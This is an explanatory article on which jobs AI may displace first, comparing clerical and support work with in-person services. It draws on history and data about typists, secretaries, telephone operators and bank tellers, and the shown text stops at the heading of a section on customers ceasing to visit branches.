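# Which jobs AI displaces first: clerical and support work, and why in-person services may last longer

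## What is claimed, and which jobs are meant?

Economists and journalists often predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will displace clerks, secretaries and call-center agents early, and cooks, cleaners, carers and repairers late. They mostly mean software like ChatGPT, which learned from huge amounts of text and can draft a letter, answer a customer's question or fill in a form when asked. Clerical and support workers spend much of the day doing tasks like these for managers, colleagues or customers. In-person services, such as lifting a patient or clearing a drain, require the worker to be physically with the customer or on the customer's premises, and a program that writes well cannot do that work.

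The argument has historical precedents. Large offices once kept pools of typists, and telephone companies once paid operators to connect calls by hand.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument combines three claims that people tend to state together, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The clerical-first claim is that AI will displace the tasks clerks and assistants do for others before it displaces other work. Michelle Yin, an economist at Northwestern University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "The most affected jobs are secretaries, are routine clerks." She and her colleagues had recalculated exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In the same article, Jung Ho Choi, an accounting professor at Stanford, gave a reason that has little to do with the software's abilities. Back-office work is not a company's main function,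 so managers may see it as a cost center and look there first for savings.

Calling a job the "first" to be displaced also requires a comparison with other jobs, and the comparisons vary. Yin compared secretaries with computer scientists and data scientists. A study described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *See which jobs are most threatened by AI* (2026) ranked both secretaries and web designers as more at risk than janitors. That ranking supports the idea that desk workers are displaced before manual workers, but it gives much less support to the idea that clerks are displaced before other desk workers.

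The self-service claim is that clerical tasks often disappear because the people whom clerks used to serve do the tasks themselves with a machine's help, as when a manager types her own letters or a traveler books his own flight. The machine need not match a good clerk, as long as it makes doing the task less trouble than asking someone else to do it. Some of the labor survives, since the manager now spends minutes on letters that no one counts as clerical work. Clerical tasks can also be automated without self-service, as when an insurer's software sorts claim forms overnight and the customers do nothing they did not do before.

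The in-person claim is that physical and face-to-face work lasts longer. *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies it to work that has partly moved online, such as therapy, tutoring and life coaching. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the whole economy.) The essay predicts that AI will compete very well for the online version of these services but remain weak face to face, and that customers will still feel some distrust of machines. These are two separate reasons, since machines do some things badly, and people may want a human even when a machine does the thing well. Better robots would weaken only the first.

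Each claim can be true without the others. Clerks could be displaced first by back-office software, without any self-service. Self-service could explain how secretarial work shrank in the past, even if AI displaces programmers or web designers before secretaries. In-person work could outlast all office work even if clerks are far from the first to be displaced. Self-service can also replace in-person work, as when diners order from a screen at the counter.

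### Tasks, jobs and displacement

A task is a single unit of work, such as typing a letter or lifting a patient. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does for an employer, and an occupation is a category statisticians use to group similar jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* describes secretaries outside legal, medical and executive offices as people who draft correspondence, schedule appointments, keep paper and electronic files and give information to callers. A machine might take over the drafting while a secretary still deals with callers.

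Automation means a machine doing a task that a worker used to do. Because it happens task by task, it does not translate directly into lost jobs. If software halves the time a secretary spends on letters, her employer might assign her to more managers and hire fewer secretaries, or might ask for more letters.

Technology can also complement workers instead of replacing them, by raising the value of their remaining tasks. The typewriter did this in the early twentieth century. As *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* points out, typewriters cannot write by themselves, and employment of typists grew as offices bought them.

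The same AI tool can be a complement or a form of self-service, depending on who uses it. At a May 2026 session that Fortune (2026) described, administrative assistants said they use AI to make flyers, scout restaurants for executives' events, write captions for the company's social media accounts and draft procedures. The software complements their work, but an executive could also ask it for a restaurant directly, which would be self-service. Some participants said AI will never replace the emotional intelligence and relationship building that mark a good assistant. Fiona Young, whose business Carve trains executive assistants to use AI, told the magazine that demand for her training had shifted massively since 2023. That is good evidence that assistants, or their employers, think the skill matters, but weak evidence of how many assistants those employers will want later.

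Displacement is a fall in demand for workers in an occupation because machines do its tasks. Employers can lay workers off or hire fewer people. Layoffs have a date and a headcount, and employers often announce them. Reduced hiring is harder to see. When a clerk retires or moves to another job, the employer may not advertise the post, and potential applicants never learn that there might have been a vacancy.

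Employers could cut many office and administrative support jobs by not replacing workers who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 1.7 million openings a year in these occupations between 2025 and 2035, because that many workers leave them and would need to be replaced. That is nearly one in ten of the group's roughly 17.8 million jobs. If employers left one opening in five unfilled, the group would shrink by about 2 percent a year without layoffs. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that human resources executives see AI leading to merged roles and avoided hires more than dismissals.

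The word "because" in the definition matters just as much. The SIEPR economists note that some firms that cite AI when they cut staff seem to be freeing cash for AI investment or reversing pandemic over-hiring. Brookings, a Washington research institute, suggests discounting such announcements because chief executives look better blaming AI for a hiring freeze than admitting they hired too many people.

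### What "first" can mean

An occupation can be displaced first in three senses. It may be the first whose tasks machines can do to an acceptable standard, the first in which employers or customers actually use machines for those tasks, or the first in which employment visibly falls.

These need not happen in the same order. A Brookings review of the research notes that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure to AI but low on current use of it. Clerical work might therefore be among the first that AI could do, yet well behind software development in adoption. Yin's remark about secretaries rests on exposure, so it concerns what AI could do, while Choi's point about cost centers concerns where managers will choose to use it.

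Employment usually changes after firms adopt a technology, sometimes long after. Firms bought many personal computers during the 1980s, but measurable gains came only in the late 1990s, after firms had also acquired new software, retrained staff and reorganized departments, according to the SIEPR account. People in the technology industry disagree sharply about whether AI will take as long or move much faster. Employment could even fall first, because managers who expect AI software to improve may stop hiring clerks before they make any serious use of it.

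### Which occupations count

American statisticians sort jobs into about 830 occupations in 22 civilian groups. The group closest to clerical and support work is office and administrative support. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says workers in this group prepare and organize documents, track products and provide information to the public. The group had 17.8 million jobs in May 2025. It was the largest of the 22, with 11.4 percent of employment, according to the Bureau's *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026).

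Most in-person services are spread across four occupational groups: food preparation and serving, healthcare support, building and grounds cleaning and maintenance, and personal care. Together these groups had about 29.4 million jobs, or 19 percent of the total. Repair work is in other groups, with mechanics in one and the country's 757,000 electricians in another that also includes construction laborers.

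The table lists the main occupations on each side and a few small ones that come up often in arguments about automation. The figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| Clerical and support work | Jobs, May 2025 (millions) | In-person services | Jobs, May 2025 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 3.28 | Home health and personal care aides | 4.31 |
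| Customer service representatives | 2.60 | Fast food and counter workers | 3.85 |
| General office clerks | 2.46 | Cooks | 2.65 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.37 | Waiters and waitresses | 2.27 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 0.91 | Janitors and cleaners | 2.21 |
| Billing and posting clerks | 0.40 | Nursing assistants | 1.45 |
| Bank tellers | 0.33 | Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.86 |
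| Data entry keyers | 0.13 | Childcare workers | 0.52 |
| Word processors and typists | 0.04 | Hairdressers, hairstylists and cosmetologists | 0.31 |

Home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation in the country, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026). Only two clerical occupations, customer service representatives and general office clerks, are in the top ten. Secretaries would also be in the top ten if the bureau did not split them into four occupations for this ranking. Almost a million of them are medical secretaries.

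The official categories fit the argument only roughly. Office and administrative support includes 329,000 mail carriers and 817,000 shipping, receiving and inventory clerks, many of whom handle physical things all day. It also includes 261,000 hotel desk clerks, who serve guests in person. Healthcare support includes medical transcriptionists, whose work is typing. Cashiers (3.1 million) and retail salespeople (3.9 million) are hard to place because they deal with customers face to face, but customers can often find, scan and pay for goods without them. The 3.4 million registered nurses do in-person work, but statisticians class them as health professionals.

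Women held 70.5 percent of office and administrative support jobs in 2025, compared with 47.1 percent of all jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Household Data Annual Averages*. They made up 89.6 percent of receptionists, 82.7 percent of bookkeeping clerks and 64.8 percent of customer service representatives. About 15 percent of working women have office and administrative support jobs, compared with under 6 percent of working men, so if AI does displace clerical jobs first, the early losses will fall mainly on women. Many in-person occupations are also mostly female. Women are 93.2 percent of childcare workers and 86.9 percent of nursing assistants, though only 43.7 percent of cooks and 36.2 percent of janitors.

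### Where the numbers come from

Most of the evidence about these occupations comes from three kinds of data. One is the employer survey that supplies the figures in the table. The Bureau of Labor Statistics samples about 1.1 million workplaces and asks how many people they employ in each occupation and at what wage. The survey leaves out the self-employed, workers in private households and most of farming. It is very detailed, but each year's estimates pool three years of responses. The May 2025 figures include answers going back to November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a sudden change caused by AI would show up late and look smaller than it was.

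In the monthly household survey (officially the Current Population Survey), interviewers ask people about their own work, so it includes the self-employed. That makes a big difference in some trades. The household survey counts 747,000 hairdressers and 1.1 million childcare workers, while the employer survey counts 306,000 and 519,000. But the household survey counts under a million fast food and counter workers, while the employer survey counts 3.9 million. Self-employment can't explain that gap, which most likely arises because workers and their managers describe the same job differently.

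Household survey figures for a single occupational group also vary a lot from month to month. FRED's *Employment Level* (2026) shows office and administrative support employment, not seasonally adjusted, falling from 17.1 million in November 2025 to 16.3 million in December. Sampling noise and seasonal changes are far more likely causes than three-quarters of a million clerks losing their jobs in a month. The October 2025 figure is missing because a government shutdown stopped the interviews.

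Payroll records come from private companies that process wages, above all ADP. They list workers' ages and precise occupations, and they cover enough people for researchers to follow groups too narrow for the much smaller household survey, such as customer service representatives aged 22 to 25. But they include only firms that buy the service. The best-known series, by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms over five years, so it misses hiring at companies that opened during that time and job losses at those that closed.

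## How did the typing pool and the secretary decline?

Managers now type most of what secretaries once typed for them, a clear case of self-service inside the office. The change took more than thirty years. At first, firms did nearly the opposite, moving typists into central rooms and buying them better machines.

### A memo in a 1960s office

A manager in the 1960s usually dictated his memos to a secretary, who took them down in shorthand, a script of abbreviated signs that let her keep pace with speech. She typed each memo and retyped the page if he changed a sentence. Then she made copies, sorted them into sets, sent them around the building and filed one in a cabinet. The journalist Rowland Manthorpe describes these steps in *The case of the disappearing secretary* and adds recollections from his mother, who went to secretarial college after leaving school in 1972. With letters, the secretary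 also put the typed page in a book for her boss to sign and got it back from him afterwards.

Larger offices often divided the steps among several people. Stenographers took dictation and typed it up, typists in a pool worked through drafts, and file clerks filed. Each repeated one small part of the process all day. A private secretary had a much wider job, which included keeping the manager's diary and deciding which callers reached him. Some firms replaced shorthand with dictating machines, and a typist who might never meet the manager typed from his recording.

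A machine that typed well could therefore take over nearly all of a typist's job but only a small part of a general secretary's. According to one set of findings that office experts quoted in the early 1970s, a general secretary spent 19 percent of her time typing, including proofreading, and another 2 percent taking dictation.

### Word processing before the personal computer

When the phrase "word processing" reached American offices around 1970, it meant a way of organizing typists, not software. Ulrich Steinhilper, who sold typewriters for IBM in Germany, said he had thought of the phrase in the 1950s because he wanted the company's typewriter business to sound as important as its data processing business. The trade magazine *Administrative Management* campaigned for the idea.

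The plan was to take typing away from secretaries and give it to specialists in a word processing center. Managers would dictate by telephone to recording machines in the center, and operators would type all day from the recordings. Walter Kleinschrod, the magazine's editor, thought the general secretary typed too little to be good at it and spent much of her day waiting for something to do. He suggested that a well-supervised center could speed up typing by 500 to 1,000 percent. Efficiency experts had made much the same case for dictating machines and typing pools half a century earlier.

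The usual equipment was an IBM typewriter, first sold in 1964, that recorded keystrokes on magnetic tape. An operator corrected a mistake by going back and typing over it, and the machine then typed a clean copy by itself at about 175 words a minute. In 1972 it cost $7,875. Machines with a full-page screen followed in 1973, at $18,000. At those prices a firm needed someone to use the machine all day, which is probably the main reason typing stayed with specialists through the 1970s.

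Many word processing centers disappointed the firms that set them up. One company removed every typewriter from its office floors over a weekend so that nobody could avoid the new center. An operator in Evanston, Illinois, wrote to a trade magazine that she earned the lowest salary in her office and that two-thirds of the word processing staff had left within a year. By 1975 an IBM vice president had admitted that IBM had pushed the idea on firms it might not suit.

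Personal computers ended the need to share a machine. During the 1980s firms put them on ordinary desks, and by the end of the decade most offices kept a typewriter only for forms and envelopes. Editing moved first from the centers to department secretaries, then increasingly to managers and professionals. The share of secretaries who used a computer at work rose from 46 percent in 1984 to 77 percent in 1989, according to Dillender and Forsythe (2022), *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*. Manthorpe's mother went on maternity leave in 1982 and returned to find that the bosses had begun typing, "seemingly overnight." Her employer leased computers to businesses, so it probably made this change earlier than most. Email spread in the mid-1990s and eliminated much of the printing, copying and delivering that had followed typing.

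### How many typists and secretaries are left?

The number of secretaries was still growing while firms set up word processing centers. Leon (1982) reported in *Occupational winners and losers* that it grew by 927,000 between 1972 and 1980, the largest gain of any American occupation. That was a 31 percent increase, compared with 19 percent for total employment. Stenographers were among the ten occupations that lost the most workers, each of which lost at least 60,000.

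The counts after 1980 come from several sources and are not fully comparable. The 1994 figure in the table is a Labor Department estimate that the Las Vegas Sun's *Office professionals* reprinted. The later figures come from FRED's *Employed full time*, a set of series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes from the household survey, and they exclude part-time and self-employed workers.

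| Year | Secretaries and administrative assistants | Word processors and typists | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2,949,000 | – | All workers |
| 1980 | 3,876,000 | – | All workers |
| 1994 | 3,349,000 | – | Labor Department estimate |
| 2000 | 3,330,000 | 282,000 | Full-time employees |
| 2004 | 2,657,000 | 239,000 | Full-time employees |
| 2015 | 2,223,000 | 68,000 | Full-time employees |
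| 2019 | 2,069,000 | 36,000 | Full-time employees |
| 2025 | – | 48,000 | Full-time employees |

The number of secretaries fell steeply after 2000, at least ten years after most of them had a computer. Full-time secretaries dropped by a fifth in four years, which was more than half of the total decline up to 2019. In 1994, the Labor Department still expected 390,000 more secretarial jobs by 2005. Manthorpe argues that computers at first increased administrative employment because the economy was booming in the 1990s and firms wanted more coordination. The small rise in secretaries between 1992 and 1994, about 25,000, fits this account but is weak evidence for it.

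As a share of all jobs, the decline began earlier. Dillender and Forsythe put office and administrative support at under 12 percent of American employment in 1950 and nearly 17 percent in 1980. By 2016 the share was back to its 1960 level. Their figures for the decades around 1980 come from the census, which is taken every ten years, so the peak may have come some years before or after 1980. Even so, managers typing their own letters are very unlikely to have started the decline, because few of them had a computer in the early 1980s. It more likely began with firms computerizing payroll, billing and order entry, which they had been doing since the 1960s.

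Secretaries are still a large occupation. The employer survey for May 2025 counted 3.28 million, including part-timers, so the figure is more comparable with the one for 1980 than with the one for 2019. Secretaries fell from about 4 percent of workers in 1980 to about 2 percent of employee jobs in 2025. At the 1980 share, there would now be about 6.2 million. The comparison is rough because it uses two surveys, but that could not explain a gap of almost 3 million. By Manthorpe's count, the 2021 census of England and Wales found 238,210 personal assistants, secretaries and typists, or 0.9 percent of the workforce.

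Typists came much closer to disappearing. Their number fell 84 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, from 257,020 in the *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* to 41,930 in May 2021. The employer survey showed about 40,000 typists in both 2021 and 2025, so the apparent recovery in the household survey, from 23,000 full-time typists to 48,000 over the same period in FRED's yearly figures, is probably sampling noise.

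### Who was doing the clerical work?

While the number of secretaries held up, managers and professionals were already doing a good deal of clerical work themselves, as Peter Sassone found in *Office Productivity*. Sassone, an economist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to find out whether office computer systems paid for themselves. Between 1985 and 1994 he studied 20 departments of five large American companies, including a manufacturer, a commercial bank and an electric utility. There, 1,719 employees in 95 offices logged their time in diaries that listed the tasks done in their kind of office.

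He then graded each task by the lowest-ranking employee who could reasonably do it. Filing, for instance, counts as administrative support work even when a vice president does it. The table shows the percentage of working time each group spent on work at its own level and on administrative support. The rest went to work at other levels.

| Group | People | Work at own level | Administrative support work | Non-productive time |
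|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 197 | 29.9 | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| Senior professionals | 550 | 41.5 | 18.7 | 12.4 |
| Junior professionals | 336 | 51.8 | 18.2 | 16.5 |
| Technical support | 311 | 68.4 | 11.0 | 14.7 |
| Administrative support | 325 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 11.0 |

Managers spent only about 30 percent of their time managing and 29 percent doing the work of senior professionals. Professionals of both ranks spent about 18 percent of their time on administrative work. Multiplying each group's share by its size shows that people outside the administrative support staff did about 46 percent of all the administrative work in these offices.

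Administrative work costs a firm more when a professional does it, because a professional's time is more expensive than an assistant's. Sassone assumed a 40-hour week and 46 working weeks, or 1,840 hours a year. A senior professional who costs the firm $60,000 a year therefore costs $32.61 an hour, and an assistant who costs $25,000 a year costs $13.59. An hour of filing costs about $19 more when the professional does it. Going by the average diary, a senior professional spent about 344 hours a year on administrative work, which cost roughly $11,200. An assistant working at the same speed would have cost about $4,700.

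That comparison leaves out the time it takes to delegate. As an invented example, suppose a professional can type a short letter in 12 minutes, at a cost of $6.52. If she delegates it, she might spend six minutes dictating and two checking, and the assistant might spend 12 minutes typing, for a total cost of $7.07. Typing it herself is cheaper, even though her time costs more than twice as much as the assistant's. Self-service can therefore make sense for short tasks and still waste money on long ones, such as formatting a hundred-page report.

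### The 15 percent saving

To estimate the cost of the whole pattern, Sassone modeled a typical department of 91 people with a payroll of $4.305 million. It had 11 managers, 28 senior and 16 junior professionals, 18 technical support workers and 18 administrative ones. He kept the weekly hours of each kind of work fixed, including 165 hours of management and 1,094 hours of administrative support, but changed how people divided their time. In the new version, managers spent half their time managing, assistants spent 90 percent of theirs on administrative work, and only 5 percent of anyone's time was non-productive. The best quarter of the departments he had studied came close to this.

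The remaining problem was to find the cheapest staff that could do all the work. With M managers, S senior professionals, J junior professionals, T technical and A administrative support workers, the payroll to be minimized is

75,000M + 60,000S + 45,000J + 35,000T + 25,000A

and each kind of work sets a condition. For administrative support the condition is

2M + 2S + 4J + 4T + 36A ≥ 1,094

because an assistant now supplies 36 hours of such work a week, while a manager still supplies two. The answer is about 6 managers, 23 senior professionals, 15 junior professionals, 14 technical workers and between 25 and 26 assistants. The payroll falls to $3.631 million, a saving of 15.7 percent, and the department has more assistants than before.

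About half of that saving comes from less idle time rather than from assistants. The department needs 3,177 productive hours a week. If everyone is productive for 38 hours out of 40, 83.6 people of any rank can supply those hours, which accounts for the entire drop in headcount from 91. Less idle time alone would cut the payroll by around 8 percent, and the cheaper mix of staff provides the rest. Sassone says the method works without the cut in idle time, but the 15.7 percent figure includes it.

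He also modeled what happens when a firm buys computers and dismisses support staff to pay for them. His example office has four managers, 20 professionals and 12 support workers, and every hour of management or professional work creates two hours of support work. If the office dismisses six support workers, the remaining staff have to cover their work, and professional output falls by 20 percent while payroll falls by 8 percent. Even if new technology makes support work 25 percent faster, output falls by 5 percent. By the same arithmetic, an office that bought the technology and kept all 12 support workers would raise output by about 17 percent. These results depend heavily on the two-to-one ratio, which he assumed rather than took from the diaries.

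The diaries don't show why the offices had come to look like this. They record how people spent their time after computers had started to arrive, and there are no earlier diaries from the same departments, so managers may have been doing as much clerical work in 1975. Sassone hypothesized that because firms budget by headcount, a department allowed one more person hires a professional. He also hypothesized that firms cut support workers first because they are cheap to replace, and that some firms paid for computers by employing fewer secretaries.

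The firms may also have been wasting less than Sassone thought. The grading of tasks depends on a judgment about what someone could "reasonably" delegate, and an engineer who lays out her own table may be thinking about the numbers as she does it. Five companies are a small sample, and the model describes only offices where managers and professionals create the clerical work themselves. Sassone notes that a model of the back office, where such work comes in from outside and automation had mostly succeeded, would look very different.

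### What employers wanted from the remaining clerks

Dillender and Forsythe studied office work after personal computers had become common. They used more than eight million online adverts for office and administrative support jobs, posted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2016, and counted the kinds of software each one named. Most of the software was familiar, such as Word and Excel. They could track the same job title at the same firm in the same area and compare each advert with earlier ones for the same post.

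Adverts that named more software tended to require more education and experience. With each additional technology, an advert was 1.6 percentage points more likely to state an educational requirement, which a little over half of adverts did. Among those that did, employers were more likely to require a college degree and less likely to accept a high school diploma. Within the same job, the required experience rose by about 0.12 years. These increases are small for each technology, but an advert could name several.

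The tasks changed too, but hardly any went away. Employers who asked for more software skills also listed typing, copying and record keeping more often than before. Among the routine tasks, only physical chores such as cleaning and moving materials became rarer. Employers also added legal, accounting and human resources tasks, along with research, writing and management, so an assistant's job came to include some of what paralegals and accountants do. They asked for less sales and marketing work.

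*The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) had found a different pattern in 4.2 million newspaper adverts for all occupations from 1960 to 2000. Words for routine office-type tasks fell from 1.01 to 0.57 per thousand, mostly because the wording of adverts for the same occupations changed rather than because workers moved between occupations. Dillender and Forsythe think the difference may come from the medium. Newspapers charged for space, so employers dropped whatever mattered least, while an online advert can list everything. If so, the online adverts are weak evidence that assistants still spent much time typing.

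The two economists compared local labor markets to see what happened to employment. They predicted each area's use of office software from its historical mix of jobs and the national spread of software in those jobs, so that a local boom would not be mistaken for an effect of technology. Where predicted use was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between areas), office support employment was about 1 percentage point lower, and wages for office workers with degrees were over 3 percent higher. Total employment rose, but all of the gain went to college-educated women, and wages outside office work fell by about 4 percent for people without degrees.

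The adverts are better evidence of when employers began asking for a skill than of when they adopted the technology, since an employer who first mentions Excel in 2012 may have used it since 1995. Employers had also begun asking for somewhat more education in the years before they named any software, although the increase in the year they first did was much larger.

### Where the work went

Some of the old clerical work has disappeared. Offices no longer take shorthand for memos, retype a page to fix one wrong word or sort carbon copies into sets. Manthorpe gives the example of a NASA manual in the typewriter era. When it was revised, someone had to find every copy in the building and replace the old page with the new one. A shared online document makes that job unnecessary. He adds that meetings which once had detailed minutes came to have a few bullet points, so in this case offices gave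 up some of the record as well as the labor of producing it.

A second part of the work passed to other staff. Office workers now type their own letters, arrange their own meetings, book their own flights and file their own expenses. Customers took on some clerical work too, for example by dialing their own calls. In Sassone's diaries, clerical work took somewhere between a seventh and a fifth of a manager's or professional's week. The diaries predate online booking and most email, so the share today could be much higher or lower. Because people took over some of the work, the figure of 3 million "missing" secretaries overstates how much machines took over.

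The rest survives in jobs with other names. In Manthorpe's account, routine clerical labor turned into human resources, business operations and compliance, which are still mostly women's work. He doesn't estimate how many of these jobs descend from clerical work, and a count would be hard to make. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found 912,000 human resources specialists and 1.07 million project management specialists in May 2025, but many of them do work that secretaries never did. The secretary's job had been changing in the same direction. In the mid-1990s, a professional association found that 48 percent of its secretary members trained other staff and 33 percent supervised them, though its members were probably more senior than most secretaries. The share of office support workers with a college degree rose from less than 1 percent in 1950 to 21 percent by 2015. Around that time, employers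 were adding bookkeeping and legal research to assistants' duties.

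## What did automation do to telephone operators and bank tellers?

Telephone callers and bank customers have also taken over work that clerks once did. American telephone companies replaced local operators with dials one city at a time, mostly after 1920, and in each city the number of young women working as operators fell by at least half almost immediately. There were about as many bank tellers in 2010 as when cash machines began to spread, but their numbers fell steeply after customers started banking on their phones.

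### How operators connected calls

Early telephones had no dial. Every subscriber's line ended at a switchboard in the local exchange, which typically served up to 10,000 subscribers. The caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a socket. Calls to another exchange went along a trunk line and passed through more operators.

This became expensive as the network grew, because the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of subscribers. N subscribers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten subscribers and nearly 50 million for 10,000. By 1920 the telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators. The work was fast and tiring, and as many as 40 percent of operators left each year, so a large share of young women did it at some point. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates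 that about 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 had been operators. AT&T, which ran most of the network, hired no Black operators until after 1940.

The dial let callers connect their own local calls. Each turn sent electrical pulses that moved a series of switches at the exchange until the circuit to the other telephone was complete. Inventors had a working system in the 1890s, but AT&T found it no better than operators on cost or performance and did not recommend it for large cities until 1917. Converting an exchange took two or three years of preparation, including new telephones and directories, but engineers made the final change in a few minutes by cutting the wires to the old switchboard. Operators still handled long-distance calls, inquiries and emergencies, which required more experience.

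Dialing took callers a few seconds, and Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that the new system saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. So callers took on very little labor by dialing for themselves, much less than managers do by typing their own letters.

### Cities with and without the dial

Similar cities often switched to dial telephones years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. If young women's work changed in Lawrence in the late 1920s but not in Lowell, the dial is a likely cause.

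Feigenbaum and Gross made this comparison for 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had converted by 1940. They took the dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and the employment figures from the complete censuses of 1910 to 1940. Larger cities tended to convert earlier, so the economists allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. Companies might also have converted places where jobs were about to become plentiful, which would have hidden some of the damage, but allowing for each city's expected employment growth did not change the results.

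After a city automated its telephone exchanges, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The lost jobs were nearly 2 percent of all the jobs this group held.

National totals gave little sign of this. The telephone industry had 182,000 operators in 1930, far more than in 1920, although almost a third of AT&T's telephones already had dials. It still had 153,000 in 1940. Traffic was growing, and many cities had not converted to dial. The change was clearer in who did the job. Young, white, American-born women made up 69 percent of operators in 1920 and 28 percent in 1940. Companies with high turnover could reduce the number of young workers largely by hiring fewer of them. Someone tracking only the national total would have noticed the change about ten years late.

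### The women who were already operators

Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because most changed their surnames when they married. To get around this, Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach old records to their ancestors' pages. Their example is Daisy Fay, who marries Tom Buchanan in *The Great Gatsby*. A search for her maiden name in the 1930 census would miss her, but a descendant who knew about the marriage could link the records under her two names.

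This gave them 27,473 operators they could find ten years later, fewer than one in five of the original group. They weighted the sample to make it more representative. They then compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in her neighborhood, and looked at whether the gap differed in cities that converted.

Conversion reduced an operator's chance of still having the job ten years later by about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third. Few of the displaced women found other work in the telephone industry. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Among the women still working, conversion raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. Feigenbaum and Gross had no record of each woman's wages, so they used typical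 earnings in her occupation. They would therefore have missed any pay cut within the same occupation.

These averages may seem modest partly because many women of that time left paid work within ten years anyway, which limits how much difference conversion could make. A 1933 report by the Women's Bureau of the US Labor Department covers 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs in other industries, and about a third were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

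### Why did younger women still find work?

Women who reached working age after conversion were about as likely to have a job as those before them. The employment rate of women aged 16 to 25 changed by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. The margin of error on the employment estimate is about 0.8 points either way, so the data don't quite rule out a loss as large as the fall in operator jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found similar results for larger cities and for women aged 26 to 35, which makes a loss that large less likely.

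The table shows how conversion changed the jobs that young women did, in percentage points of all working women in each age group.

| Job | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlor worker | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Other office clerk | −0.21 | −0.31 |

The smaller changes could be due to chance, and so could the increase in secretarial work among the younger group. Restaurant work clearly grew for both age groups. It paid less than operating a switchboard, and the typical pay of the occupations that 16- to 20-year-olds worked in fell by about 2 percent. Typical pay hardly changed among women aged 21 to 25, who more often became secretaries.

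To explain the recovery, Feigenbaum and Gross tried to rule out other causes. Wages did not clearly fall, but their only wage data come from the 1940 census, and they cannot exclude a change of 10 percent. Young white women did not take a larger share of secretarial or restaurant jobs, so they do not seem to have pushed out other workers. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after conversion, so cheaper service cannot have helped other businesses expand.

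They conclude that employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor who had never had a stenographer might hire one to take patient notes, and "medical stenographer" did become a job title in this period. Economists call this "new work," and some of their models predict that automation encourages it. The evidence for it is fairly good for secretaries, but the same test found none for restaurant workers, who account for more of the increase among the youngest women.

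The recovery was weaker where employers had less reason to hire young women. Cities with a lot of manufacturing, which mostly employed men, recovered less. In cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after conversion.

This case also may not carry over to AI, because dial telephones displaced women from one kind of support work while another was growing. Offices kept adding secretaries until about 1980. AI could shrink several kinds of support work at once, so a displaced call-center agent may find fewer secretarial jobs too.

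### Cash machines and extra branches

Politicians have used bank tellers to argue opposite things about technology. *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (Conversable Economist, 2015) recounts that in 2011 President Barack Obama cited cash machines as an example of businesses managing with fewer workers. Vice President J. D. Vance more recently cited tellers as a reason not to fear AI, because the machines did not put them out of work.

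The first American cash machine opened on Long Island in 1969, and there were about 100,000 in the country by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015. The machines took over tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits, at a cost of 27 cents a transaction instead of $1.07. Yet Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) reports that the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of machines grew almost sixfold.

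*Toil and Technology*, by the economist James Bessen (2015), gives the usual explanation. It reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

These figures imply a small decline in teller jobs rather than stable employment. If each branch had 35 percent fewer tellers, banks needed about 54 percent more branches to employ the same number. Urban branches increased by only 43 percent, so urban teller jobs would have fallen by about 7 percent. Small towns or differences between surveys may explain the discrepancy, but the new branches offset most of the loss rather than all of it. Governments were also relaxing limits on where banks could open branches at the time, so cash machines were only part of the reason for the growth.

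Bessen adds that the tellers' remaining tasks became more valuable. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them loans and other products. That may describe what banks wanted, but it did not make the job well paid. The median teller earned $43,030 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers, and Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* found that only 4 percent of tellers move up to better-paid roles such as loan officer.

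### When customers stopped visiting

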